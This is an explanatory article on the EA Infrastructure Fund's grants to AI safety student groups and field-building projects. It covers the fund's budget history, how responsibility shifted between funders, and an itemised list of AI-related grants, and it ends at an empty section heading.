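# EA Infrastructure Fund grants to AI safety university groups and field-building projects

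## What is the EA Infrastructure Fund, and what do its records show?

Effective altruism (EA) is a social movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or working time. They give mainly to global health, animal welfare and the prevention of catastrophes, and in recent years above all to AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. The movement's dominant funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy during most of the events described here. *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), a hostile article in Jacobin, reports that the funder granted roughly $840 million in 2025, including nearly $490 million for work on long-term and existential risk, overwhelmingly AI safety.

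The EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) is a much smaller grantmaker. It funds work that maintains and grows the effective altruism movement, including local and student groups, courses, podcasts, fundraising websites and research into which causes deserve priority. EA Funds, which collects donations and distributes them as grants, runs the EAIF alongside funds for animal welfare, global health and, until August 2026, the long-term future. EA Funds opened on 28 February 2017 as a three-month trial, according to *Update on Effective Altruism Funds*. It separated from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the movement's central organisation, in 2020 and rejoined it in mid-2025. The EAIF was called the EA Meta Fund until August 2020. The movement uses "meta" for work that helps other charitable work.

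### Who pays and who decides

Individual donors give to the EAIF through a website, but for years a large part of its money came from Open Philanthropy. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism — Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund* reproduces the record of one such grant, for $500,000 in October 2021. Open Philanthropy counted it towards "growing the community of people working to reduce global catastrophic risks", so some of the fund's money was given for a purpose close to AI safety.

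Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds, reported in *EA Funds organisational update* (2023) that Open Philanthropy had supplied a substantial part of the EAIF's budget over the previous year and all of EA Funds' operating costs. Parikh also reported that Max Daniel, who had chaired the EAIF since mid-2021, had worked at Open Philanthropy as well since November 2022, and that Daniel's supervisor there sat on the board of EA Funds' parent charity. One long-standing donor replied that the EAIF and its sister fund had come to look like a "slush fund" for friends, but then allowed that this impression might be out of date.

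A handful of part-time managers make the decisions. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) lists three regular managers and a guest for that spring, plus a temporary chair who advised on grants. Applicants have been able to apply at any time since June 2021. The managers first "desk-reject" applications that are out of scope or plainly too weak. Each remaining application then goes to one person, who reads the plans, consults references and writes a recommendation. According to Barnes and Zhang's *June 2023* (2023), Tom Barnes, as an assistant fund manager, did the main investigation on a number of grants and wrote the notes, while other managers made the final decisions. The managers can also pass an application to a private donor, and the resulting grant need not be made public.

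The standard for approving applications was less settled than the procedure suggests. Daniel wrote after the first round of 2021 that the biggest uncertainty in many decisions was where to set the minimum bar. The committee made 26 grants in that round, but Daniel could imagine a reasonable strategy that would have produced perhaps fewer than five.

### Why a community fund paid for AI safety groups

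An AI safety group is typically a student society that runs reading groups and courses about risks from AI. The Long-Term Future Fund, which EA Funds set up to reduce catastrophic risks, could also plausibly fund such groups, and the line between the two funds moved more than once. The argument for funding them through the EAIF was based on what they do, whatever their subject. EA Funds' page *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund* describes the fund's niche as work that could "multiply the impact of direct work", and lists recruiting talented people to important problems as one way to do so. On this reasoning, a group that produces five researchers has done five times as much as a single researcher, for less money.

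The managers had some evidence that student groups recruit people. In the spring of 2021 they called university groups one of the most important historical sources of highly engaged EA members. They also cited unpublished survey data in which about a quarter of highly engaged recent joiners had first heard of EA at 18 or younger. This evidence is about people joining the EA movement, and it was an extrapolation to expect AI safety groups to bring people into AI safety research in the same way.

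The hoped-for path takes a student roughly from a weekly reading group to a structured course such as AGI Safety Fundamentals (which Cambridge's EA group set up), then to a supervised research project, and finally to a job or doctorate in the field. Organisers called this path a funnel, and one group in Auckland got $15,000 partly to move students through it.

The step from reading group to course is the easiest to observe. *September-December 2021* (Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2022) reported that a new EA group at Georgia Tech had 34 people in its introductory programme in autumn 2021 and then received 145 applications for its spring programmes, which included AGI Safety Fundamentals. The applications show real interest, but the figure combines several programmes and counts applicants, not people who finished. Emma Williamson, the assistant manager who cited it, conceded that quantity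 is not always a good measure in community-building.

The fund's reports give scattered cases for the later steps. Barnes and Zhang noted that three of the five people in the first run of an EU technology policy fellowship had permanent jobs in EU policy by the time the organisers applied to the EAIF. They also followed up on a biosecurity researcher who got $15,500 to move into a more impactful career. The researcher went through three final-round work trials, decided to go back and finish a PhD, and promised to return the unspent $5,500. Neither case shows what would have happened without the grant, so neither measures the grant's counterfactual effect, which is what a funder cares about. This problem is acute for student groups, because most students who sign up for a course on AI risk are already interested in the subject. Some would have entered the field anyway, through a lecturer or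 a podcast.

The managers knew that this is easy to overrate. In 2023 they granted $21,800 to print and distribute a book that promotes giving, and estimated that it might lead to about $350,000 in donations to charities. Some of them later decided, without new evidence, that they had been too optimistic about how much of that money would be given only because of the book. An estimate of how a grant affects a nineteen-year-old's eventual career is probably no more reliable than an estimate of donations.

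Two assumptions remain even if every student enters the field. The first is that more AI safety researchers make AI safer. Jacobin objects that much technical safety work has also made AI systems more capable, and notes that many effective altruists make the same complaint. The second is that the field is short of people. In 2021 nearly all of these funders agreed that it was. But by August 2026, EA Funds wrote in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) that there was now "a lot of machinery for finding and developing people", and that the shortage was of organisations that could employ them. This change of view alone doesn't show whether the earlier spending worked or the shortage was never quite where the funders thought.

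### How much the fund gave

| Period | Grants | Total | Share of applications accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round of 2021 | 26 | $1.22M | about 45% |
| May–August 2021 | – | $1.70M | just under 71% |
| September–December 2021 | 68 | $2.45M | 78.5% |
| 2022 | 264 | $11.27M | 51% |
| January–early June 2023 | 83 | $2.08M | 43% |
| Mid-June 2023–March 2024 | 41 | $1.39M | – |

The figures for 2022 and 2023 are for recommended grants, and the percentages for those years exclude desk rejections. The last total includes $168,000 that the fund had approved but not yet paid to the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Daniel and colleagues attributed the high acceptance rate at the end of 2021 to an unusually large share of applications from EA university groups, which the managers tended to approve. They put the rate for the following four months at just under 71%. If Barnes and Zhang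 counted in the same way, the 51% rate for all of 2022 implies that the managers rejected more than half of the applications they considered from May onwards.

The fund spent about $940,000 a month in 2022, $400,000 a month in early 2023, and under $150,000 a month from then until March 2024. The usual explanation begins with the November 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which also ended the FTX Future Fund, a major source of money for the effective altruism movement. The EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund*, a dated index of posts about the fund, lists a question from 6 December 2022 about why the EAIF seemed to have stopped making grants and paying out approved ones. Individual donations were also falling, which Parikh attributed partly to a poor year for crypto and technology stocks.

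The EAIF then separated from Open Philanthropy. In August 2023 Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grant with a temporary match, adding $2 for every $1 that others gave, up to $3.5 million per fund over six months. Both sides wanted the grantmaker to be visibly independent, and Daniel stepped down as chair. Parikh expected about $67,000 a month from donors, or $200,000 with the match, but thought the EAIF could spend $800,000 a month well. By 21 December donors had drawn only $1.3 million of the EAIF's match, while the Long-Term Future Fund's match had run out. The separation was also incomplete, since Open Philanthropy's *EA Funds Operating Expenses 2025* (2025) records another $602,000 for the salaries and logistics behind the grants.

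Lack of money does not explain the whole fall. The EAIF received applications at about the same pace in early 2023 (280 in five months) as in 2022 (595 in the full year), but the average request fell from about $131,000 to about $61,000. The fund approved about 14% of the dollars requested in 2022 and 12% in early 2023, with 34 applications still undecided. Applicants had scaled down their plans at least as much as the managers had tightened their standards. The fund had also stopped financing most university groups in August 2022, three months before FTX failed. In the spring of 2024 it held about $2.3 million in reserve, more than a year's spending at its recent pace. By November, Harri Besceli, one of its managers, was saying on the EA Forum that the EAIF was not short of funds.

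Grants recovered somewhat afterwards. Besceli (2025) reported 40 grants worth $1.4 million in 2024, which overlaps with the last row of the table, and 34 worth $2.4 million in 2025 up to the time of writing. Earlier in 2025, Jamie Harris, the other manager, announced in *EAIF is now more funding constrained* (2025) that money was tighter again but the bar for grants had risen only slightly.

### How to read the two public records

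Two sources show which AI safety groups the EAIF has funded. The fund's payout reports describe its grants in a given period and sometimes explain why it made them. EA Funds' *Grants Database* lists 1,591 grants made by all four funds between 2017 and 2025, each with a recipient, an amount, a date and a one-line purpose.

The payout reports became less detailed over time. In the spring of 2021, the managers wrote whole paragraphs on their hopes and doubts about a $5,000 grant. By the end of that year, the reports listed only a name and a sum for several student groups. Barnes and Zhang explained that the fund, short of staff, had since made the reports a low priority and put up the database instead. Their own report covers January 2022 to June 2023 but discusses only nine grants in detail, all from 2023. No payout report gives the managers' reasoning for the 264 grants made in 2022, the fund's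 biggest year.

The headings can mislead too. The June 2023 report gives a total of $2,079,927 at the top, but this covers only 2023 grants; the $11.27 million for 2022 appears in the text below. The five payout totals since 2021 on the fund's page add up to $8.8 million, which leaves out more than half of the money. The dates on that page can also mislead, since the entry for the first quarter of 2022 covers grants from September to December 2021.

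Neither record has a category for AI safety groups. The database has filters for fund, date, recipient and size. The report to March 2024 sorts its grants by type, but it puts a machine-learning course for AI safety researchers under "EA-related Groups" and a stipend for exploring AI alignment research under "Individual Funding". The closest category is in Besceli's breakdown for 2024, which lists $86,574, or 6% of the total, for community building specific to one cause or career path, but this could include causes other than AI. The practical way to find AI safety grants is to search the one-line purposes for words like "alignment" and "AI safety", though this will miss general EA groups that ran AI courses on the side.

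Some grants are hard to identify or missing from the records. Since November 2021, grantees have been able to decline a public report. Two did so in the last four months of 2021, and the fund referred five more applications, worth $261,530, to private funders. Between June 2023 and March 2024, eight recipients asked for anonymity. Their grants came to $521,206, well over a third of the total for that period. Any total for AI safety drawn from these records is therefore a minimum.

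The records also disagree on some amounts. A grant for community building in Barcelona is listed at $5,622 in a copy of the database and $5,657 in the payout report, a negligible difference. The gap is larger for a grant to an anonymous organiser for EA Anywhere, an online group. The June 2023 report lists $52,500, while the database copy lists $34,300 for what looks like the same grant. The fund and CEA had agreed to cover separate parts of that person's work, which may explain the difference. Some dates differ too, with an office grant in Norway listed in the second quarter of 2023 in one record and in July in the other.

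EAIF has published no payout report for grants made after March 2024. In late 2025 Besceli promised one, first writing "weeks" and then "over the next few months", but in mid-November 2026 the fund's page still listed nothing newer. The public records of later grants are one-line database entries, which stop in 2025, and Besceli's table of totals by project area.

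## How was AI safety field-building divided between the EAIF and the Long-Term Future Fund?

### 2021: one fund for all local groups

In May 2021 the EAIF began assessing applications for salaries to organise local, national and university groups. It left certain locations to CEA, whose Community Building Grants programme already paid organisers there, and CEA continued to cover costs like room hire and food. In November, after consulting the other funds, the EAIF's managers announced that they planned to assess every local group's application, "no matter the group's scope" (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021, *May-August 2021*). Their examples were animal welfare groups, rationality groups and groups focused on existential risk. AI safety groups are in the last category. On paper, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) kept the AI safety work that did not involve a local group.

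The reason was that the managers had learned how to judge community building and thought that much of this knowledge would apply whatever a group discussed. Where it did not, they could ask the other funds' managers or a specialist. But they were already short of time, and from September 2021 Emma Williamson usually took the lead on group applications, supervised by Buck Shlegeris, one of the regular managers.

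### August 2022: student groups go to Open Philanthropy

The EAIF accepted applications from student groups for only nine more months. In August 2022, it announced that it would immediately stop considering any student group that could apply to Open Philanthropy's University Organizer Fellowship, which had opened that summer. This affected more than EA groups, because Open Philanthropy also wanted to fund groups on longtermism, rationality, forecasting and particular causes, including risks from advanced AI.

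Daniel and Williamson, who wrote most of the announcement, said the EAIF had lacked capacity for several months. Leaving an area that another funder covered well seemed to them a way to save time with little downside. They also thought that decisions about student groups were high-stakes. They quoted Asya Bergal of Open Philanthropy, who also chaired the LTFF, on organisers' "outsized effect on the community and its culture", and concluded that these groups needed a funder with time to think about strategy.

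Daniel and Williamson expected student groups to notice little difference, except perhaps in their chances of getting funded. The EAIF had accepted just under 85% of university groups' applications, while Open Philanthropy was accepting about 68%. If the two pools of applicants were alike, a group's risk of rejection roughly doubled, from about 15% to 32%, but the pools may well have differed because Open Philanthropy's programme was new. Daniel and Williamson thought a stricter standard was probably right, but admitted that they were partly deferring to Open Philanthropy because they had done little strategic thinking of their own about student groups.

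They also acknowledged drawbacks. Organisers would lose the monthly check-ins that came with an EAIF grant. Some might find it more daunting to apply to Open Philanthropy, which also decided on other grants they might want. Errors would be more correlated, because no other funder would be there to catch the mistake if Open Philanthropy misjudged a type of group. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was leaving the same area, which made this last drawback larger. In *CEA is discontinuing its focus university programming*, it said it was ending its scheme for paying organisers at selected universities and sent them to Open Philanthropy as well. By April 2024, Open Philanthropy (2024) had recommended about $5.87 million to organisers through the fellowship, for groups of all kinds.

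Under the exceptions, the EAIF could still fund many kinds of AI safety field-building. It would still pay a student to build skills in a particular cause, fund retreats and programmes that spanned several universities, and support organisations that served student groups. City and national groups could still apply. The EAIF could therefore fund a retreat for AI safety students from five universities, but not an AI safety club at any one of them.

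### What the LTFF funded anyway

Between January 2022 and April 2023, the LTFF made several grants to groups or gatherings that the published rules assigned elsewhere. The first four grants in the table come from *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which lists the LTFF's grants from that period, and the last comes from EA Funds' grants database.

| Date | LTFF grant | Amount | Funder under the published rules |
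|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | A year of gatherings to discuss AI safety | $10,000 | EAIF |
| May 2022 | Connecting and expanding the AI safety community in Canada | $87,000 | EAIF |
| October 2022 | Setting up AI safety groups at three Swedish universities | $10,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2022 | A community hub for EA in London | $50,000 | EAIF |
| April–June 2023 | AI safety community events in London | $8,000 | EAIF |

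The entries in the last column are judgements based on brief rules and one-line descriptions, and some are debatable. A series of events, for example, is not quite a group. The Swedish organiser may have wanted a stipend to start new groups, and it is unclear whether Open Philanthropy's fellowship would have covered that. The London hub is harder to explain, because general EA community building was central to the EAIF's work.

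Some overlap came from applicants who did several things at once. One person in Buenos Aires got $6,000 to study AI alignment for six months and start a local discussion group. David Quarel got $5,613 for a project with the Cambridge AI Safety group, but this was a research grant to build experimental demonstrations of deceptive AI systems.

In other cases the two funds paid for the same kind of thing. The LTFF gave $68,750 in March 2022 for an EU technology policy fellowship, and in 2023 the EAIF funded what appears from its description to be the same programme. In the second quarter of 2023 the LTFF gave $5,000 to a meetup in Atlanta for readers of the rationalist blog Astral Codex Ten, while the EAIF gave $1,000 for rationality meetups in New York. The LTFF also paid someone $14,000 to retrain for organisation-building and EA community-building.

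The LTFF gave little to groups, however. Six grants in Bergal and colleagues' list clearly involve AI safety groups, gatherings or national communities. They total about $136,000, roughly 1% of the $13.0 million the LTFF recommended over the period, and one organiser in Canada received $104,000 of the $136,000. The true total is probably somewhat higher, because 52 grantees declined a public report and one anonymous grant of $32,568 is described only as "AI safety field-building". Most of the LTFF's money went to individual researchers and to training programmes such as SERI MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with mentors and received $316,000.

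### December 2023: principles-first EA

*EA Infrastructure Fund's Plan to Focus on Principles-First EA* (Parikh and Zhang, 2023) proposed abandoning the 2021 rule. The EAIF would now support the community of people who try to do the most good "without presupposing specific empirical beliefs about the world". Its two examples of such beliefs were views on when advanced AI will arrive and on whether shrimp are sentient. An AI safety group assumes that AI is among the most important problems, so "a community-based AI safety or animal welfare group" fell outside the new scope, as did an introductory website on AI safety. Under the plan, people doing community work for one cause should apply to that cause's fund, which for AI safety meant the LTFF.

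The 2021 managers had grouped applications by activity because they thought someone who could judge one kind of group could judge another. Parikh thought it was harder to decide what counted as a good result. The EAIF's managers repeatedly had to compare, for example, a career in global health with a career in reducing long-term risks, and experience with student groups doesn't settle that comparison. Parikh found the fund's ultimate goal so unclear that its performance was hard to assess.

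Donors who cared only about AI safety, or not at all about it, also could not easily tell what a gift to the EAIF would fund. Open Philanthropy, which had supplied more than 80% of the EAIF's money in 2022, could make its own enquiries, but the small donors on whom the fund now hoped to rely had less time to do so. Narrowing the remit would also help other funders see which areas the EAIF no longer covered.

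This is a good argument for narrowing the subject matter, but a weaker one on measurement. The indicators Parikh and Zhang suggested include the number of people who use EA principles to make large decisions and the quality of discussion on the EA Forum. Both seem harder to measure than the number of students who go from an AI safety course into a research job.

Parikh and Zhang tested the new scope on hypothetical applications. In one, an organiser wants $45,000 to run an EA group for professionals in a US tech hub for nine months. They could not decide which fund should pay. They thought it should be the LTFF if the group ended up discussing mostly AI safety, which they considered likely in a tech hub, and the EAIF if it discussed EA more broadly. But a fund manager has to decide from the organiser's plan before the group has met, and the members may turn out to work at AI companies and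 want to talk mostly about AI safety.

A commenter asked which fund a hypothetical biologist should apply to if there were a 75% chance they would use the grant to work on biological risks and a 25% chance they would use it to work on global health. EA Funds replied that it was "pretty unclear", then gave the EAIF as an off-the-cuff guess. The EAIF would look for people who used EA principles to choose a career, but would not publish exact criteria because it feared applicants would tailor their applications to them. Both the commenter and EA Funds worried that people would misrepresent single-cause projects as principles-first ones.

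The ambiguity mattered little to applicants, since the funds could pass applications to each other. It mattered more to the donors the change was supposed to help, because money they gave for cause-neutral work could still support what was in effect an AI safety group.

The main objection in the comments was that some projects would lose their only funder. Jason, who raised it, was thinking mostly of global health, where the corresponding EA fund did not take applications. He found the LTFF a fairly convincing alternative for projects on long-term risks, and Zhang agreed that global health was the most important short-term problem with the plan. AI safety organisers whom the EAIF turned away could still apply to the LTFF, but they had no assurance of funding. Bergal and colleagues reported in mid-2023 that the LTFF had put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that met its standard,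 because it did not know how much money it would have.

### How the EAIF applied the plan

The December 2023 post was formally a proposal. When an organiser at EA Netherlands welcomed it as a big change, EA Funds replied that the fund was not fully committed to the plan and warned against making large irreversible decisions based on it. Under the proposed timetable, existing recipients would receive exit grants in early 2024, and a three-month trial would begin in April.

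Later in 2024, Harri Besceli confirmed that the managers were happy with the principles-first focus and had no plans to clarify it further. Besceli was "a bit conflicted" about this, because a more developed vision would help the managers choose grants and donors decide whether to give. The managers preferred to spend their time finding out what the EA community needed. As a result, the clearer metrics planned for early 2024 did not appear.

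In practice the fund did move away from AI safety. In December 2024 Jamie Harris invited applications on four themes: reasoning and integrity, EA's reputation, new sources of donations, and areas that Open Philanthropy's main donor had stopped supporting. Harris's examples of recent grants included rationality workshops in the Netherlands and a Polish website for donations to several causes, but no AI safety projects. Harris also told applicants that they did not need to be fully "principles first" themselves, since that was the fund's strategy and not a belief they had to share. A small share of the EAIF's money in 2024 still went to community building for a single cause or career path, perhaps under grants approved before the new scope took effect.

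### Who funds AI safety student groups now

In 2022 the EAIF handed student groups over to Open Philanthropy, saying that Open Philanthropy had more capacity to think about them. Rose (2024) announced in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* that CEA, which had funded EA student groups before 2022, would fund them again from the end of the year. Rose wrote that Open Philanthropy had been "an okay home" for the programme but was not set up to be an excellent one, because its staff did not spend all their time on student groups.

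AI safety groups, which made up the vast majority of the rest of the programme, stayed in it for the time being, but Open Philanthropy stopped paying new undergraduate organisers of any kind of group. Its surveys had found that stipends increased organisers' motivation and hours, and that a few could not have organised without them. Organisers also reported that other students often took a mildly or moderately negative view of the payments. Rose decided that people who already had to explain unusual ideas about AI should not also have to defend their pay, and called the decision difficult.

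Oliver Habryka, an LTFF manager, objected that Open Philanthropy was giving up a cost-effective grant to look frugal, which a club devoted to cost-effectiveness would struggle to explain. Another commenter answered that recruiting is most of an organiser's job, so a payment that puts students off may not be cost-effective. Jason, who had raised the lost-funder objection a year earlier, pointed out that unpaid organising favours students with family money. The surveys cannot settle the disagreement because they covered organisers and not the students who stayed away.

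In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed the programme and handed most AI safety student groups to Kairos, a non-profit founded in 2024 to bring people into the field. Its replacement, the Pathfinder Fellowship, gives each group $500 to start with and then money for a budget that organisers draw up with an experienced mentor's help (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025, *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*). Organisers spend it through a card with a limit, so the money no longer passes through a student's own bank account. Some graduate students can also get a stipend. Covarrubias and Topaz expected to apply a standard similar to Open Philanthropy's and to fund groups at similar levels. The fellowship takes only groups on AI safety or AI policy, and EA groups have to apply to CEA.

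Kairos (2026) reported that Pathfinder had grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100, and that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had given it $50 million for two years. The money also covers research mentoring, workshops and a planned incubator, so the total is a poor guide to how much student groups will get. Applications for the 2026 fellowship closed on 28 July (Ogar, 2026, *Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students*).

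The handover gave the groups support from people who work on them full-time, which neither the EAIF nor Open Philanthropy had managed to provide. It did much less to address the correlated errors that worried Daniel and Williamson in 2022. The money still comes from the same foundation, and Kairos thanked Bergal for helping to shape its strategy.

### The merger and the end of the LTFF

In *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, published on 30 April 2025, Parikh, Robinson and Howie set 1 July as the target date for the merger. They promised that each fund's donations would stay with that fund and that the funds' scope would not change immediately. They had not decided whether the EAIF or CEA's groups team should make grants to EA groups, as both had done before. They also acknowledged that a merger could make it harder for projects competing with CEA to get funding.

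Loïc Watine, who became director of EA Funds in January 2026, wanted a full-time head for each fund. That spring, Watine was recruiting new leaders for the LTFF, which would get a new strategy and probably a new name. By August the plan had changed, and the LTFF closed. Parikh explained in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that the LTFF's managers had decided to step back because many other funders now supported AI safety and they saw more valuable uses of their time. Parikh had also found that the most exciting grants, such as those to for-profit companies or for work close to policy advocacy, often created legal or reputational risks for CEA. EA Funds did not pass on the LTFF's name because the fund's record reflected the judgement of particular people, and EA Funds thought a new team should build its own reputation.

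The LTFF had about $3.7 million left. Three-quarters was to go to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Habryka had just started. The remaining quarter, about $0.9 million, was to seed the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF), which EA Funds launched on 11 August 2026.

The TAIF's remit covers AI safety field-building more clearly than either of its predecessors' did. Technical safety and governance come first, and EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* also lists training for researchers and "infrastructure, such as field-building". Grants typically run from $10,000 to $150,000. Parikh and Zhang would have sent a tech-hub group that was mostly about AI safety to the LTFF, but its organiser could now apply to the TAIF instead. The remit doesn't exclude student groups, but Pathfinder already exists for them, and the TAIF's managers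 are more interested in founding organisations than in finding more students.

The new fund is also starting small, with a seed grant of about what the LTFF was spending each month in the spring of 2023. EA Funds planned to raise several times more, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. It promised a first quarterly report before the end of 2026 and, as of early December, does not seem to have published one.

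That leaves the EAIF with no formal responsibility for AI safety groups and no settled funding focus. Watine called its future focus "an open question" in the spring and left it to the next head, who will also run Community Building Grants at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Applications were due by 22 April. In *Head for the EA Infrastructure Fund* (2026), CEA later gave a deadline of 10 August and still asked candidates which types of grants and grantees the fund should prioritise. CEA does not appear to have announced an appointment since.

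## Which AI safety groups and projects did the EAIF fund?

The EAIF has never had a separate programme for AI safety. It made its AI safety grants alongside others for office rent, podcasts and stipends for city group organisers, and their total depends on how they are counted. The table includes a grant if the public description of its purpose names AI safety, AI alignment or AI governance, or clearly refers to one of them in other words. Dedicated grants had no other stated purpose, while mixed grants also paid for something else. The one exception is the fellowship run by Training for Good, an organisation that prepares people for careers in policy and other fields. The fellowship is included because its description mentions only "emerging tech", a term that covers AI.

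| Date | Recipient | Purpose | Amount | Kind | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–August 2021 | Shauna Kravec and Nova DasSarma | Computing for AI safety researchers | $50,000 | Dedicated | Payout report |
| 2022 | Training for Good | Work only partly about AI | about $593,000 | Mixed | Database |
| 2022–23 academic year | UC Berkeley's EA group and new AI safety group | Support for both groups | about $39,000 | Mixed | Database |
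| January 2023 | Emily Grundy | Evaluating the organisation AI Safety Support | $5,930 | Dedicated | Database |
| Early 2023 | Training for Good | EU Tech Policy Fellowship | $114,411 | Mixed | Payout report |
| Early 2023 | Hear This Idea | Podcast, including a series on AI risk | $35,328 | Mixed | Payout report |
| April–June 2023 | Athraa Alezzi | Internship at EA Hungary on AI governance | $1,750 | Dedicated | Database |
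| April–June 2023 | Anonymous | A year of running an EA group | $79,500 | Mixed | Database |
| September 2023 | Oliver H. | Machine learning bootcamp in Oxford | $16,709 | Dedicated | Both |
| September 2023 | Alex Holness-Tofts | Exploring careers in alignment research and field-building | $28,061 | Dedicated | Both |
| September 2023 | EA Hungary | Staff of EA Hungary and BudAI | $25,866 | Mixed | Both |
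| October 2023 | Anonymous | Study before a move into AI safety | $46,000 | Dedicated | Payout report |
| December 2023 | Robert Reason | Research at three organisations, including the Bristol AI Safety Centre | $8,485 | Mixed | Payout report |

Where the two records differ slightly, the table gives the payout report's figure.

The six dedicated grants total about $148,000. The seven mixed grants total about $896,000, but $707,000 of that went to Training for Good, and the fund has not published how much of it paid for work on AI. Based on this list, the EAIF gave AI safety at least $148,000 and at most about $1.04 million. The true figures are probably higher, because the list is thinnest for 2022, the fund's biggest year. None of the six dedicated grants dates from that year, more likely because the list is incomplete than because the fund made none.

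The share can be estimated more fairly from the three periods for which the fund published nearly complete lists of grants: May to August 2021, September to December 2021, and mid-June 2023 to March 2024. The fund made 151 grants in those periods, worth $5.5 million. Four of them, worth about $141,000 (2.5% of the money), were dedicated to AI safety. The share was highest in the last period, at 6.5%. None of the 68 grants from the last four months of 2021 had AI safety as its stated purpose, even though the fund had announced that November that it would assess groups focused on existential risk.

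### Student and local groups

Only one grant on the list went to an AI safety club at a university. EA Funds' grants database records about $39,000 for UC Berkeley's EA group and a new AI safety group there for the 2022–23 academic year, but does not give each group's share. The EAIF made the grant near the end of the short period when it was responsible for such clubs.

The number is probably small partly because students at the time mostly learned about AI risk in general EA groups, which applied for money as EA groups. Separate AI safety clubs were a newer idea. The Berkeley grant seems to reflect the start of this change, since it gave one sum to an established EA group and its new offshoot.

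The fund also supported AI safety work in Hungary on a small scale. In September 2023 it paid staff of EA Hungary and BudAI, an AI safety group in Budapest, for six months to help students "pursue high-impact careers". The grant's description does not mention AI safety, so the grant is on the list only because of BudAI. The database lists the recipient as Baksa Gergely Gáspár, who had received $2,400 in late 2021 for EA groups in Budapest and at ELTE, a university in the city.

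The smallest grant in the table is $1,750 for Athraa Alezzi's internship at EA Hungary. Its stated purpose includes 24 hours of community building with a focus on AI governance. This presumably means 24 hours a week, since 24 hours in total would work out to $73 an hour. Another EA Hungary intern got $4,000 for five months, and at that rate Alezzi's grant would have lasted about two months.

The largest grant to a local group has the weakest case for inclusion here. An anonymous recipient got $79,500 to run and expand a general EA group for a year. According to the grant entry, the organisers "expect impact on AIS [AI safety] and Biosecurity and other causes", which is a hope about what members would go on to work on. Many EA organisers could have written the same about their own groups, though most didn't.

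No grant on the list paid for a stand-alone AI safety reading group or retreat. The closest is $8,075 to Harry Taussig in late 2021 for a retreat for students from four Pennsylvania colleges who had come through introductory EA courses, but the grant description does not mention AI. However, Longterm Wiki's *4 month salary for independent research and AIS field building* (2026) records an LTFF grant to Benjamin Sturgeon in South Africa, who planned to coordinate reading groups, research projects and hackathons with AI Safety Hub. His salary also covered independent research, which may be why the application went to the LTFF.

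### Training and career changes

The Oxford bootcamp was a small version of the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, California, first ran in early 2022. Over a few weeks, MLAB participants who could already program did exercises in building and training neural networks to prepare for experimental safety research. The Oxford version was for "promising existing AI safety researchers" who wanted to improve their machine learning, so it did little to bring new people into the field. Training existing researchers is also field-building, but it has a different aim from funding a student club. The bootcamp was cheap, at about $16,700, though the fund did not publish how many people it expected to attend.

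Two other grants helped individuals move toward AI safety work. Holness-Tofts received $28,061 to explore alignment research and field-building for six months. The fund already knew Holness-Tofts from 2021, when it made two grants totalling $79,057 for teaching EA ideas to teenagers and Daniel and colleagues called Holness-Tofts "an excellent fit" for that work. An anonymous recipient got $46,000 for three months of intensive study before moving into AI safety. This was about $15,300 a month, more than three times Holness-Tofts's rate, and the grant description gives no reason for the difference.

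The EAIF gave no public reasons for either stipend. Barnes and Zhang's report includes Max Daniel's general thoughts on career-change grants, prompted by a $13,200 grant to someone choosing between research, policy and entrepreneurship. Daniel wanted to know which causes and careers an applicant had in mind, how well they might do in them, and how the money would change their plans. Applicants did not need experience in EA or a highly specific plan. But Daniel warned that many people struggle without a manager or a timetable, and that learning on the job can be more efficient than studying alone.

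Daniel also told such applicants to consider the LTFF, which routinely gave stipends of this kind. Between April and September 2023, the LTFF made at least a dozen grants to people who wanted to learn AI safety skills or test whether they were suited to the field, ranging from $1,739 for six months of self-study to $115,000 for a master's degree. The EAIF's two stipends look much like these, and may reflect which fund the applicants chose more than any plan the EAIF had for AI safety.

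### Policy careers and a podcast

Training for Good's EU Tech Policy Fellowship was an eight-month programme for graduates who wanted to work on technology policy in the European Union. Most of the EAIF's $114,411 grant paid stipends for eight graduates on placements at think tanks, and some of it went towards a retreat. The grant came to about $14,300 per graduate.

Michelle Hutchinson, one of the EAIF's regular managers, investigated the application and thought the model made sense because think tanks often cannot afford to take on graduates, and graduates cannot afford to work unpaid. The previous five fellows seemed impressive, and the organisation's references were very positive. The main worry was that EU policy might matter less than US policy, in which case the fellowship could do harm by drawing people to Brussels who could have worked in Washington. The managers disagreed about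 how serious this risk was, but Training for Good had at least thought about how to limit it.

That worry makes sense for AI in particular, since most leading AI companies are American. AI was also an obvious subject for a placement in 2023, when the EU was negotiating its AI Act. But the fund did not report how many of the eight fellows worked on AI, and any of them could have worked on another technology instead.

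The same problem is worse for Training for Good's 2022 grant of about $593,000, which was five times as large. This is the most important uncertainty about any single grant on the list. If only a quarter of the money went to work on AI, that would roughly equal the total of the six dedicated grants, which are all the fund can otherwise be shown to have spent purely on AI safety.

Hear This Idea, a podcast by Fin Moorhouse and Luca Righetti, had a smaller and clearer AI component. The $35,328 grant paid for a year of part-time work, including producing a short series on reducing existential risks from AI and running a scheme that gave small grants to other media projects. About a third of listeners were students, and the vast majority did not yet work full-time on EA topics, so the managers thought the podcast could influence careers. To help gauge the grant's counterfactual effect, they estimated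 that somewhat more than a quarter of listeners did not already follow the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the EA movement.

### Services for researchers

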